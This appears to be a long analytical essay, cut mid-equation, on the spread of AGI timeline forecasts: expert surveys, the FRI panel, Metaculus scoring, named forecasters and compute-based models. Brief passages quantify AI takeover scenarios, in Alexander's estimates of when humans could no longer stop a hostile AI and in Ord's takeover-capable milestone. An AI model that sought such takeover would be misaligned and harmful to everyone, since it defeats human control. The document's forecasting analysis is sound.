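Forecasts change most depending on whether the question asks about all tasks (HLMI) or all occupations (FAOL). The table below shows the forecast wait for each, in years from the date of the survey.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from survey to 50% date for HLMI | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Years from survey to 50% date for FAOL | 120 | 142 | 93 | 74 |
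| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 | 56 |
| FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The gap of 56 years in the 2024 survey is the smallest so far. Both dates have come closer, but the last row of the table shows that the wait for FAOL is longer than ever in proportion to the wait for the other milestone. This suggests that researchers are not beginning to see the two milestones as one. Portfolio reports that the survey team still does not know why the gap is so large.

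The order of the two dates is even stranger than the gap between them. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, but in the survey it is far lower.

Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is the assumption of no major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question includes. A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. If HLMI implies FAOL, then for any year t:

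P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

By 2051, the aggregate forecasts give FAOL a 20% chance and HLMI at least 50%. If the assumption of no disruption explained the whole gap, respondents could put the chance of no disruption at no more than 0.20/0.50, or 40%. They would have to think a major disruption to science within 28 years at least 60% likely. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe this is the typical view, so the assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

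The other difference is what respondents did just before they answered. The questionnaire for the previous survey (AI Impacts, 2022) puts the questions about occupations in a seven-part block. In 2023, respondents first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and said when that would happen. They answered the FAOL question only after this. By then they had already given a date for one of the hardest cases, so a consistent respondent could hardly put FAOL much earlier.

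HLMI respondents did not go through these steps, although "every task" also includes the hardest ones. They may have pictured a typical task, or the kind that AI developers use as a benchmark. If so, the FAOL answers could be better considered. But a vivid example of an occupation that is hard to automate could also make people overestimate how long automating it will take. A survey could measure the effect by dropping the earlier questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

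People disagree about whether the gap is a framing effect. Adamczewski considers it legitimate to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, which in principle should get the same forecast. The 2022 questionnaire labels the block on occupations "HLMI via jobs", which suggests that AI Impacts started from a similar view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also presents the gap as a framing effect. However, it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a far lower bar than the survey sets, and an earlier date for HLMI would be unsurprising if it were the one used.

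The case for two different events is that respondents may not think of a job as a list of tasks. Someone can believe that machines will soon beat people at any assignment with clear instructions and still doubt that a machine could run a hospital ward for a year, noticing what needs doing and dealing with whatever comes up. The HLMI definition, read literally, includes running the ward, because that is also a task. But if respondents read "task" more narrowly, their HLMI forecast is a reasonable forecast for an easier milestone, and analysts who quote it as the date for "every task" overstate what it covers.

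Asking about past progress gave an answer close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolated at the same pace, their estimates gave a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL in the direct forecasts. This method ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, so we can't use it to determine which date is right for all human work.

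The choice of milestone also affects the spread. When respondents named years, their median answers gave an 80% interval of 60 years for FAOL and 45 for HLMI. But the FAOL interval is much narrower in proportion, since its late end is only 2.5 times as far away as its early end, compared with ten times for HLMI. Respondents disagree with each other more about FAOL. The late respondent's 90% date is about fourteen times as far away as the early respondent's for FAOL, and about seven times for HLMI. A typical individual is therefore relatively sure that FAOL is several decades off, while respondents as a group disagree about whether it will take decades or centuries.

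Adamczewski notes that answers this sensitive to wording might mean that expert opinion on the question is "undefined or unstable", but he still favours combining them. He argues that anyone who rejected combining answers to different wordings altogether would also have to publish separate curves for people who gave years and people who gave probabilities, which the survey team has not done.

### Questions with a lowest option

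Respondents to the AI Impacts survey can name a very late date or a very low probability, but a question that offers a short list of scenarios can hide one end of the distribution. In 2025, such a question led to a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

FRI described three scenarios for AI capabilities by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario lies between them. Respondents had no option for less progress than "slow".

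A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. It argued that the lowest option should have been close to stagnation, and that the options given could anchor respondents on faster progress. As evidence, it cited a forecast on the platform Metaculus that put the arrival of household robots of this kind in mid-2032.

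An FRI report co-author replied that "best matching" accounts for slower outcomes, because a panelist who expects stagnation can still choose "slow" as the nearest description. The co-author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

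The reply is right that the question does not exclude slower outcomes, but a panelist who expects no progress at all gives the same answer as one who expects exactly the slow scenario. The result can therefore show how much weight the panel puts on the slow end, but not how far that end extends. The reply also does not address the worry about anchoring. The critic pointed out that measuring anchoring takes at least two versions of a question with different options. The FRI author said that LEAP was running tests of framing and would publish them.

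A second, more serious problem was that FRI first reported the average expert's answers as the chance of each scenario, 23% for the rapid one and 28% for the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The post compares this to an election forecast, where a predicted 55% share of the vote does not mean a 55% chance of winning.

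Reading vote shares as probabilities can distort the spread in either direction. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects the panel to disagree, with 20% choosing slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid. Her answer would be read as a 40% chance of slow or rapid progress, though she gives those outcomes no chance. Suppose another panelist gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and expects the whole panel to agree on which scenario occurred. She will answer 25% for rapid if she reports the average share she expects, but 0% if she reports the most likely share, which leaves out the chance she gives to rapid progress.

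FRI chose this format to reward accurate forecasts, which it can score against the panel's later vote. The FRI author initially defended reporting the results as probabilities, as long as they carried the "best matching" qualifier. By early December 2025, after further criticism from a forum user called titotal, FRI had changed the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

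In its April–May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel for timelines for the rapid scenario (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). A question about timing does not need a lowest scenario, because a panelist who expects AI progress to stall can give a late date.

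## Forecasting panels, platforms and named forecasters

In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, an AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In each mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to FRI's post describes this performance bar as beating top human performance, which would be stricter.

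Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and then said when they expect this to happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. For the timing, experts put the 25% point at 2039, the median at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts about nearer events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

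The experts' dates have little skew. The 25% point is 11 years before the median and the 75% point is 15 years after it, so the quantile skew is only 0.15. One reason is that the second part of the question excludes dates after 2099. The missing 20% is never mass, which here also includes futures in which AGI arrives before 2100 but most of the panel denies it. The experts' answers do not show how large that part is. The 80% is a real probability because the question asks how likely a majority is, which avoids the fault that titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* identifies in the panel's scenario question.

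The published dates may also understate the experts' collective spread. If they are medians of the experts' own quartiles, as FRI's phrase "the median expert" suggests, they leave out most of the disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all the panel's questions to individual uncertainty and about half to disagreement between individuals. If that split holds for AGI, pooling the experts' distributions would double the variance, making the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large and widening the middle half of the distribution from 26 years to roughly 37.

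### How Metaculus builds its curve

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast until the question closes. On the platform's two main AGI questions, both from 2020, users forecast when someone will announce the first system that meets a list of criteria. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has less demanding criteria than *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

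A forecaster draws her distribution by combining up to five logistic curves, each with its own weight. A logistic curve is bell-shaped, and its cumulative form is

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/s))

where m is the median and s sets the width. Its hazard rate is F(t)/s, which rises towards the constant 1/s, so its late tail eventually shrinks like an exponential's.

A logistic curve is symmetric on an ordinary calendar axis, so a single one fits AGI timeline forecasts poorly. In October 2025, Metaculus's general AI question had a median of June 2033 and a 75% point of June 2045. A single logistic curve with those values would have its 25% point in 2021. To get a long late tail without putting probability in the past, a forecaster has to add a second curve that is later or wider.

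The tool covers dates up to the end of 2199 or the start of 2200, depending on the question. Forecasters can assign only a single probability to everything beyond that limit, so someone who expects AGI in 2210 can give the same answer as someone who thinks it is impossible.

The probability after the last date deserves little trust when it is small. In December 2024, the Metaculus curve for weakly general AI had 1.0% of its probability after the last date and 0.4% before 27 March 2020, more than four years earlier. Presumably nobody intended the 0.4%, which probably comes from the early ends of logistic curves and from forecasts that people had not updated. Some of the 1.0% may be accidental too.

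Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight, and it leaves out bots by default. As with the AI Impacts answers, a median does not reflect how far the minority is from the majority. If Metaculus takes the median separately for each date, forecasters with 40% of the weight could give AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving after 2199, and the published chance of that could still be about 1%.

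The curve gives recent forecasts more weight, so it also depends on who has forecast lately. Metaculus reports that the number of people who had answered the general AI question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August. A shift in the curve over those months could therefore reflect newcomers' opinions as well as earlier forecasters changing their minds.

### What the scoring rewards in the far tail

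Metaculus scores a date forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the actual date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule is proper, meaning that people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster whose beliefs about the date have a long tail should therefore submit a distribution that shows it.

In practice, forecasters have little incentive to think carefully about the tail. Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast, equal to 1% of a flat forecast's density, or less than 0.006 percentage points a year on a range of about 180 years. This prevents infinitely bad scores, so the penalty is limited if a forecaster gives the 2150s no probability and AGI arrives then. Metaculus considered scores that use the whole distribution and give credit for being close, but the logarithmic score it uses depends only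 on the density on the day AGI arrives. If AGI arrives after the last date, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no question, using only the total probability beyond that date.

Metaculus also averages each score over the question's full scheduled period, counting every day after arrival as zero. This rule stops people from gaining by predicting early arrival at first and late arrival afterwards. But the general AI question closes in December 2199, so if AGI arrives in 2032, someone who has forecast since 2020 will keep less than 7% of her average score up to that point.

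The guarantee about honesty also assumes that forecasters care equally about scores in every century. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to arrival after 2080 but does not expect to live to see that score. If she spreads the 20% over earlier dates, in proportion to the probability she already gives them, her density rises by a quarter at each date. Her score before time-averaging is then 0.22 higher if AGI arrives by 2080, and lower only if it arrives later. Forecasters may well report their true beliefs anyway, but the points give them little incentive to do so.

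### How the Metaculus curves have moved

Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a graph from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which, within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. The forecasts have moved later since the start of 2025. The March 2026 median below comes from Longterm Wiki's stored copy of the question page, and the July 2026 medians come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

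| Question | Reading | 25% point | Median | 75% point | Years from 25% to 75% | After the last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Dec 2024 | Sep 2025 | Dec 2026 | Oct 2029 | 4.1 | 1.0% |
| | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 4.4 | 1.5% |
| | Jul 2026 | – | Aug 2028 | – | – | – |
| General AI | Feb 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 | 1.7% |
| | Aug 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 14.0 | 1.4% |
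| | Oct 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 | – |
| | Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | – | – | – |
| | Jul 2026 | – | Oct 2032 | – | – | – |

A median can move later without forecasters becoming more sceptical. The median for weakly general AI has stayed about two years away in all three readings, as it would under a constant hazard. The July 2025 forecast gave it a nearly 40% chance of arriving by July 2026. It did not arrive, and removing that probability and rescaling the rest moves the median to about mid-2029, which is the effect of waiting alone. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so the year's other events seem, on balance, to have made the forecast earlier.

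By contrast, the median for the general AI question moved 3.2 years later between February and October 2025. By a similar calculation, waiting alone would explain only a little over a year of that shift. The 75% point moved seven years later and the 25% point only two, so the late side of the curve widened most. By March 2026 the median had moved nine months earlier, and it has hardly changed since.

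The Metaculus curve's quantile skew, measured on the quartiles, was 0.44 in October 2025, much higher than the FRI panel's 0.15, although the middle half of the panel's distribution spans more years. Metaculus forecasters can choose dates up to 2199, while the panel's conditional dates stop at 2099.

### Samotsvety's forecast from the early 2020s

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published several AI forecasts early in the decade. In one round, it gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. The group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which limits the influence of any one member.

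David Atkinson recombined the individual forecasts from a later round by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers, as AI Impacts does, and then taking the geometric mean of the odds. The result has a 10% point of 2024, a median of 2043 and a 90% point of 2104, with a quantile skew of about 0.5. The chance of AGI is slightly higher than in the group's own aggregate in the near and distant future, and slightly lower in between. The thinner right tail may come from the gamma curves, which leave no probability for AGI never arriving.

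The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because its 10% date has passed and forecasters have learned a lot since it was made. Updating the curve only on the fact that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2024 would give a median of about 2047.

### Distributions published by individuals

Some forecasters publish enough of their own distributions to show the shape.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Early point | Median | Late point | Quantile skew |
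|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | after 2050 (90%) | at least 0.74 |
| Ord | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2029 (10%) | 2038 | 2126 (90%) | 0.81 |
| Alexander | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) | 0.22 |

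The last figure is not comparable with the other two, because most long-tailed curves look less skewed between their quartiles than over an 80% interval. For example, the first section's lognormal with a 12-year median has a skew of 0.60 over its 80% interval but only 0.35 between its quartiles. Even so, Alexander's curve is fairly symmetric up to 2045, and his numbers don't show how the last quarter of his probability is spread.

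Scott Alexander discusses reasons for ordinary delays in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, such as a shortage of computing power from about 2028 or trouble getting AI to learn continuously on the job. His main reason for giving some probability to dates after 2045 is that he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also wants to leave room for the smart people who think AI will develop like a normal technology. His right tail therefore reflects some deference to others as well as his own reasoning about AI.

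Alexander also gives separate estimates for what happens after AGI, including the time until humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than 3 years, 50% that it takes less than 10 and 75% that it takes less than 50. The skew between these quartiles is 0.70, far higher than for his AGI date. If the time from AGI to this point of no return is independent of when AGI arrives, a rough calculation puts his median for the point of no return in the 2050s. Alexander's 2034 date is earlier than Ord's 2038, but Ord's milestone is closer to the point of no return, which Alexander's estimates seem to place much later.

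Ord's distribution was current in March 2026. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, he still had a median of 2038, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months. He thinks AI systems that improve AI will probably not cause an explosion in capabilities, but he considers such an explosion credible. The outcome depends largely on whether AI can advance through many small adjustments or needs rare new ideas, which he thinks current models have yet to show they can produce. Even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, and Ord guesses it could then need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. That would add another, very uncertain delay before AI transforms the world.

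In 2023, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Forethought shows that the three curves overlap a lot and have roughly the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was once 2027, and his distribution has moved later since 2023. Erdil's has moved earlier, and his median for full automation of remote work is now 2045.

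The 99% threshold may itself lengthen the tail. Ord points out that such a forecast depends on the hardest 1% of jobs, including any that people reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. These jobs could delay the milestone by decades even if AI had already transformed the world.

Harder milestones can have much longer tails. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, shows 80% intervals for superintelligence that run from 2027 to 2195 in Kokotajlo's forecast and from 2028 to 2165 in his co-author Eli Lifland's.

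Some prominent forecasts have short tails. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He didn't publish a full distribution, but his wording implies very little probability after 2030.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree, one should hold a broad distribution. His first premise is that the people who disagree are intelligent and informed, and bring evidence and rules of thumb from different fields. Someone with a narrow distribution would have to think her peers very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does, although between equals that happens about half the time. His second premise is that many of these people already have broad distributions. Every forecast in Epoch AI's 2023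 summary of leading estimates has an 80% interval of at least 50 years. Ord suggests that mixing the three curves from 2023 would be a reasonable approach.

Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant hazard with a median wait of 5 years, and a peer assumes one with a median wait of 20. The table shows how her distribution, including its tail, changes as she mixes in more of the peer's.

| Weight on the peer | Median | 90% point | Chance of no arrival within 30 years |
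|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 years | 17 years | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5.3 years | 18 years | 3.3% |
| 20% | 6.2 years | 27 years | 8.3% |
| 50% | 9.3 years | 47 years | 18% |

A weight of 20% moves her median by little more than a year, but it moves her 90% point by ten years and makes a wait of more than 30 years five times as likely. So she may need a much longer tail even if she is fairly confident that she is right.

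### Has the evidence since 2024 narrowed the range?

One reply to Ord is that forecasters now have better evidence than when the disagreement began. AI systems have improved quickly, sometimes faster than forecasters expected. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

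Results like this are a good reason to move probability towards earlier dates. Alexander relies on METR's trend for the early part of his distribution, and it would be strange if a forecaster's curve had not changed since 2024. But fast progress is weaker evidence about the right tail, because people who expect a late arrival often expect fast progress to come first.

Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the current trend would stall before AGI, with the stall equally likely in each of the next 20 years. If the trend has continued for two years, her probability of a stall should fall only from 30% to 28%, because there was a 90% chance of getting this far even if a stall was coming. It should fall much further only if progress is much faster than the trend, or reaches abilities that she thought the trend would stall before reaching.

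Experts may also disagree as much after seeing new benchmark results as they did before. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks, so benchmark results are relevant to testing their timelines. But Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, and new scores can't resolve that disagreement if both forecasters predict the same ones.

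The forecasts give mixed support for narrowing the spread. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions have moved towards each other, but the middle half of the Metaculus curve for general AI widened by five years during 2025. There is a strong case for putting more probability on the next few years, but much less evidence for excluding the 2050s.

### Whose disagreement should count?

Another objection is that averaging over experts gives weight to people who know little about the question. Ord limits his argument to informed people but does not say how to tell who is informed enough. In the example above, if the forecaster can justify a weight of only 5% for the peer, her 90% point barely moves, and the peer's view hardly matters to a planner who cares about the next 20 years.

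FRI's panel provides a little evidence on how the choice of forecasters affects the forecast. When asked in what year an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Including less informed people would therefore make that forecast later and wider. But on AGI, experts and superforecasters gave the same 80% and medians only three years apart. Some people selected for forecasting skill still gave long timelines, although their skill is proven only on questions that resolve much sooner.

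Ord's second premise also holds up against this objection, because even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gives a forecast with a long tail. The long tail therefore doesn't depend on including poorly informed experts.

Another problem with counting experts is that their distributions are not independent. Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, so an average of the three would count Lifland's reasoning nearly twice. One commenter on Ord's essay, who gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, tries to avoid this by publishing numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. He says that deference would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later. Forecasts like his are the right input for a mixture like Ord's, because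 curves that include deference already reflect some of the disagreement, and mixing them counts the same opinions again.

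## Models built on computing power: where their tails come from

Some of the forecasters in the previous section start from a model and then adjust its output. Most of these models assume that AI will reach a milestone once developers train a system with enough effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same performance from half the computation doubles effective compute. Nobody knows how much is enough, so modellers spread probability over a range of possible requirements and forecast when developers will reach each one.

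### From powers of ten to years

The plausible requirements differ so much that modellers count them in powers of ten. Let G(r) be the probability that the milestone needs at most r powers of ten more effective compute than today's largest training run used, and let c(t) be the number of powers of ten that developers will have added by time t. The cumulative curve is then

F(t) = G(c(t))

If effective compute grows by a steady g powers of ten a year, a spread of w powers of ten in the compute required becomes a spread of w/g years in the forecast arrival date. A spread of six powers of ten becomes six years if compute grows by one power of ten a year, and 24 years if it grows by a quarter of a power of ten a year.

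Current growth is close to the faster of these rates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year and that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. Together these multiply effective compute by 13 a year, or 1.1 powers of ten. But part of the growth in computation comes from rising budgets, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. METR therefore keeps the 2.6-fold rate only until 2029, then lowers it from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. At these three rates, computation alone would take 2.4, 3.3 and just over 10 years, respectively, to grow tenfold.

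An invented example shows how a slowdown in compute growth affects the shape of a forecast. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a modeller thinks the milestone needs about 4 more powers of ten of effective compute, with a normal distribution whose 80% interval runs from 1 to 7. (This distribution gives a 4% chance that existing systems already meet the requirement, which a careful modeller would remove.) Effective compute grows by one power of ten a year in the fast phase and by a quarter of a power of ten a year in the slow phase.

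| Cumulative probability | Powers of ten needed | No slowdown | Slowdown at start of 2031 | Slowdown at start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2031 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 2032 | 2037 | 2040 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 2034 | 2043 | 2046 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 2036 | 2052 | 2055 |
| Quantile skew (10%–90%) | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

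The modeller's beliefs about the requirement are symmetric and the same in every column. With a slowdown in 2031, the early half of the distribution stays where it was, while the late half becomes four times as long. The skew of 0.60 comes entirely from the growth forecast.

If the slowdown comes a year earlier, the median moves three years later and every late date also moves later, but the skew falls because the slow phase now stretches part of the early half of the distribution too. A forecast can therefore have a low skew and a very late tail if its median falls after the fast phase.

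The hazard changes abruptly as well. It equals the growth rate multiplied by the chance per power of ten that the next stretch of compute is enough, given that all the compute so far was not. In the middle column, it drops from about 34% a year to 8.5% at the start of 2031. Under this model, if the milestone has not arrived by 2031, the wait could be long, because compute grows much more slowly from then on.

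*Comments on AI 2027* criticises the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027* for assuming that after 2028 computation and algorithms will both keep improving exponentially at half their previous rates, or 2.35-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that slower growth was plausible but would hardly affect his median or his most likely year. He agreed that it was a reason for a long tail, and said his 90% point was already after 2050. His reply fits the middle column, where the median falls just before the slowdown.

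A slowdown also affects what forecasters can expect to learn by waiting. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. One of the model's authors expected it to, on average, but thought that evidence for a later date could leave them less confident. Computation and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about the requirement would span more years.

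### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made this method influential with her 2020 report on transformative AI. To estimate the requirement, she considered how much computation natural processes had used to produce general intelligence. Epoch AI's 2023 review lists her anchors, which include the computation in a human brain over one lifetime and the total over the evolution of the human brain. Other anchors start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome and estimate the computation needed to train an artificial network of that size. That amount depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon, which is roughly how much data a model has to process before it gets feedback on how well it did.

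The anchors range from about 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to about 10^52, at the high end of the evolution anchor. Effective compute would take 28 years to cross that range even if it grew tenfold every year. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, reserved the other 10% for the possibility that they all greatly underestimate the requirement. The model gives no compute requirement for that 10%, so it implies no date for it.

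Cotra turned requirements into years by forecasting progress in algorithms, the falling price of computation and developers' willingness to spend. She capped spending at a share of GDP, so once developers reach the cap, their budgets can grow only as fast as the economy, and the slow phase begins. The table shows the result and her 2022 revision.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
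|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |

In the 2020 forecast, the average hazard is about 2.8% a year from 2030 to 2050 and falls to 1.8% over the next half-century, as expected when growth slows. The forecast places 22% of its probability after 2100. Almost half of that could be the 10% that Cotra reserved in case the anchors were wrong, and she did not calculate the size of that allowance.

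The tail of the 2022 revision is harder to trust. The revision's average hazard is 5.3% a year in the 2030s, 2.2% in the 2040s and 5.2% from 2050 to 2100. Nothing obvious explains why the hazard would more than double after 2050, when slower growth in spending should hold it down. Epoch AI filled gaps in the published forecasts by fitting gamma curves, which probably produced the figure for 2100. The revision is good evidence that Cotra's median moved twelve years earlier, but it only weakly supports the claim that she had nearly ruled out arrival after 2100.

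The method of combining the anchors also affects the width. Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses, so her distribution includes the disagreement between them. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum post, reports that David Roodman's main criticism in his 2020 review was of this approach. The discussion there describes an alternative from Bayesian statistics, which combines normal distributions for the same quantity by weighting each by its precision.

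Suppose one anchor implies a requirement of 10^30 operations and another implies 10^38, each with a standard deviation of 3 powers of ten. If exactly one of them is right and both are equally credible, the combined standard deviation is 5 powers of ten. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, it is only 2.1. The second calculation makes little sense for biological anchors, because a lifetime of learning and all of evolution are different ideas about what developers must reproduce, and a requirement halfway between them is not an especially good guess.

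Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called Cotra's forecast the most informative one for transformative AI, but said its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. Cotra's forecast is now mainly of historical interest. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and being right in most disputes with her critics at the time, but thinks a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible.

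Cotra's recent forecasts concern nearer events. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research and development, with no humans needed, by the end of the year. She also predicted the best AI's time horizon in December, using METR's measure at a 50% success rate. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours but kept the 10% chance of full automation by the end of the year. She considered full automation much more likely over the next three or five years than in 2026. The time-horizon revision shows how quickly new data can move an expert's estimate beyond the upper end of their earlier range, but these forecasts do not provide a new distribution for transformative AI.

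### The power law in Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors ignore how much computation AI might need. As the first section explained, they estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds from the number that have failed. In the simplest version, that chance after n failures is

1 / (n + m)

where 1/m is the chance that the very first trial would have succeeded. Laplace's rule sets m to 2. The chance of getting through the next T trials without success is the product of the chances of failing each one:

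S(T) = (n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + T − 2)/(n + m + T − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. If c stands for n + m − 1, what remains is

S(T) = c / (c + T)

This is the power law from the first section, with c in place of 12. Its median is c further trials, and its 90% point is 9c.

If the trials are calendar years and the first is 1956, when AI became a field of research, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020. With Laplace's value of m, c is 66, which gives a 55% chance of success by the end of 2100. But this assumes that a researcher in 1956 should have given AI a 50% chance of arriving that year. Davidson wanted a more sensible starting chance. At one in 300, c is 364, and the chance of success is 18% by the end of 2100 and reaches 90% around the year 5300. With a constant hazard equal to the chance in 2021, it would reach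 90% in about 840 years.

The tail is this heavy because, as in the first section's example, every failure makes a low yearly chance more credible.

Davidson's published forecast combines several versions. Epoch AI lists its probabilities as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, reaching 10% in 2044. The 2030 and 2050 figures are higher than the 2.7% and 7.6% from the one-in-300 example, probably in part because Davidson also considers the growing inputs to AI research, such as researchers' time and computation.

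Counting those inputs as trials can change the shape of the tail. Suppose research grows each year so that the total number of trials rises by 5% a year. The survival curve is still a power law in trials, but in calendar years its hazard eventually approaches that growth rate, about 5% a year, so the tail shrinks like an exponential. The tail becomes a power law again once the amount of research done each year stops growing. Davidson's heaviest tails therefore depend on counting every calendar year as one trial, or on expecting research to level off.

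The method leaves out too much to be a complete forecast for 2026, because it ignores what AI systems can already do. A forecaster who thinks recent progress shows how close AGI is should give it little weight. Even so, a 10% weight on Davidson's distribution in a mixture is enough alone to put 8% of the total probability after 2100.

### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

In newer compute-based models, AI contributes to its own development. Better systems do more of the research, which improves software faster and makes the next systems better still. Davidson built this feedback into a later model of AI takeoff, the period of rapid progress as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI's GATE model also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, which feed back into AI progress. METR's simpler model leaves these effects out.

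METR's model is small enough to show how the feedback works. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

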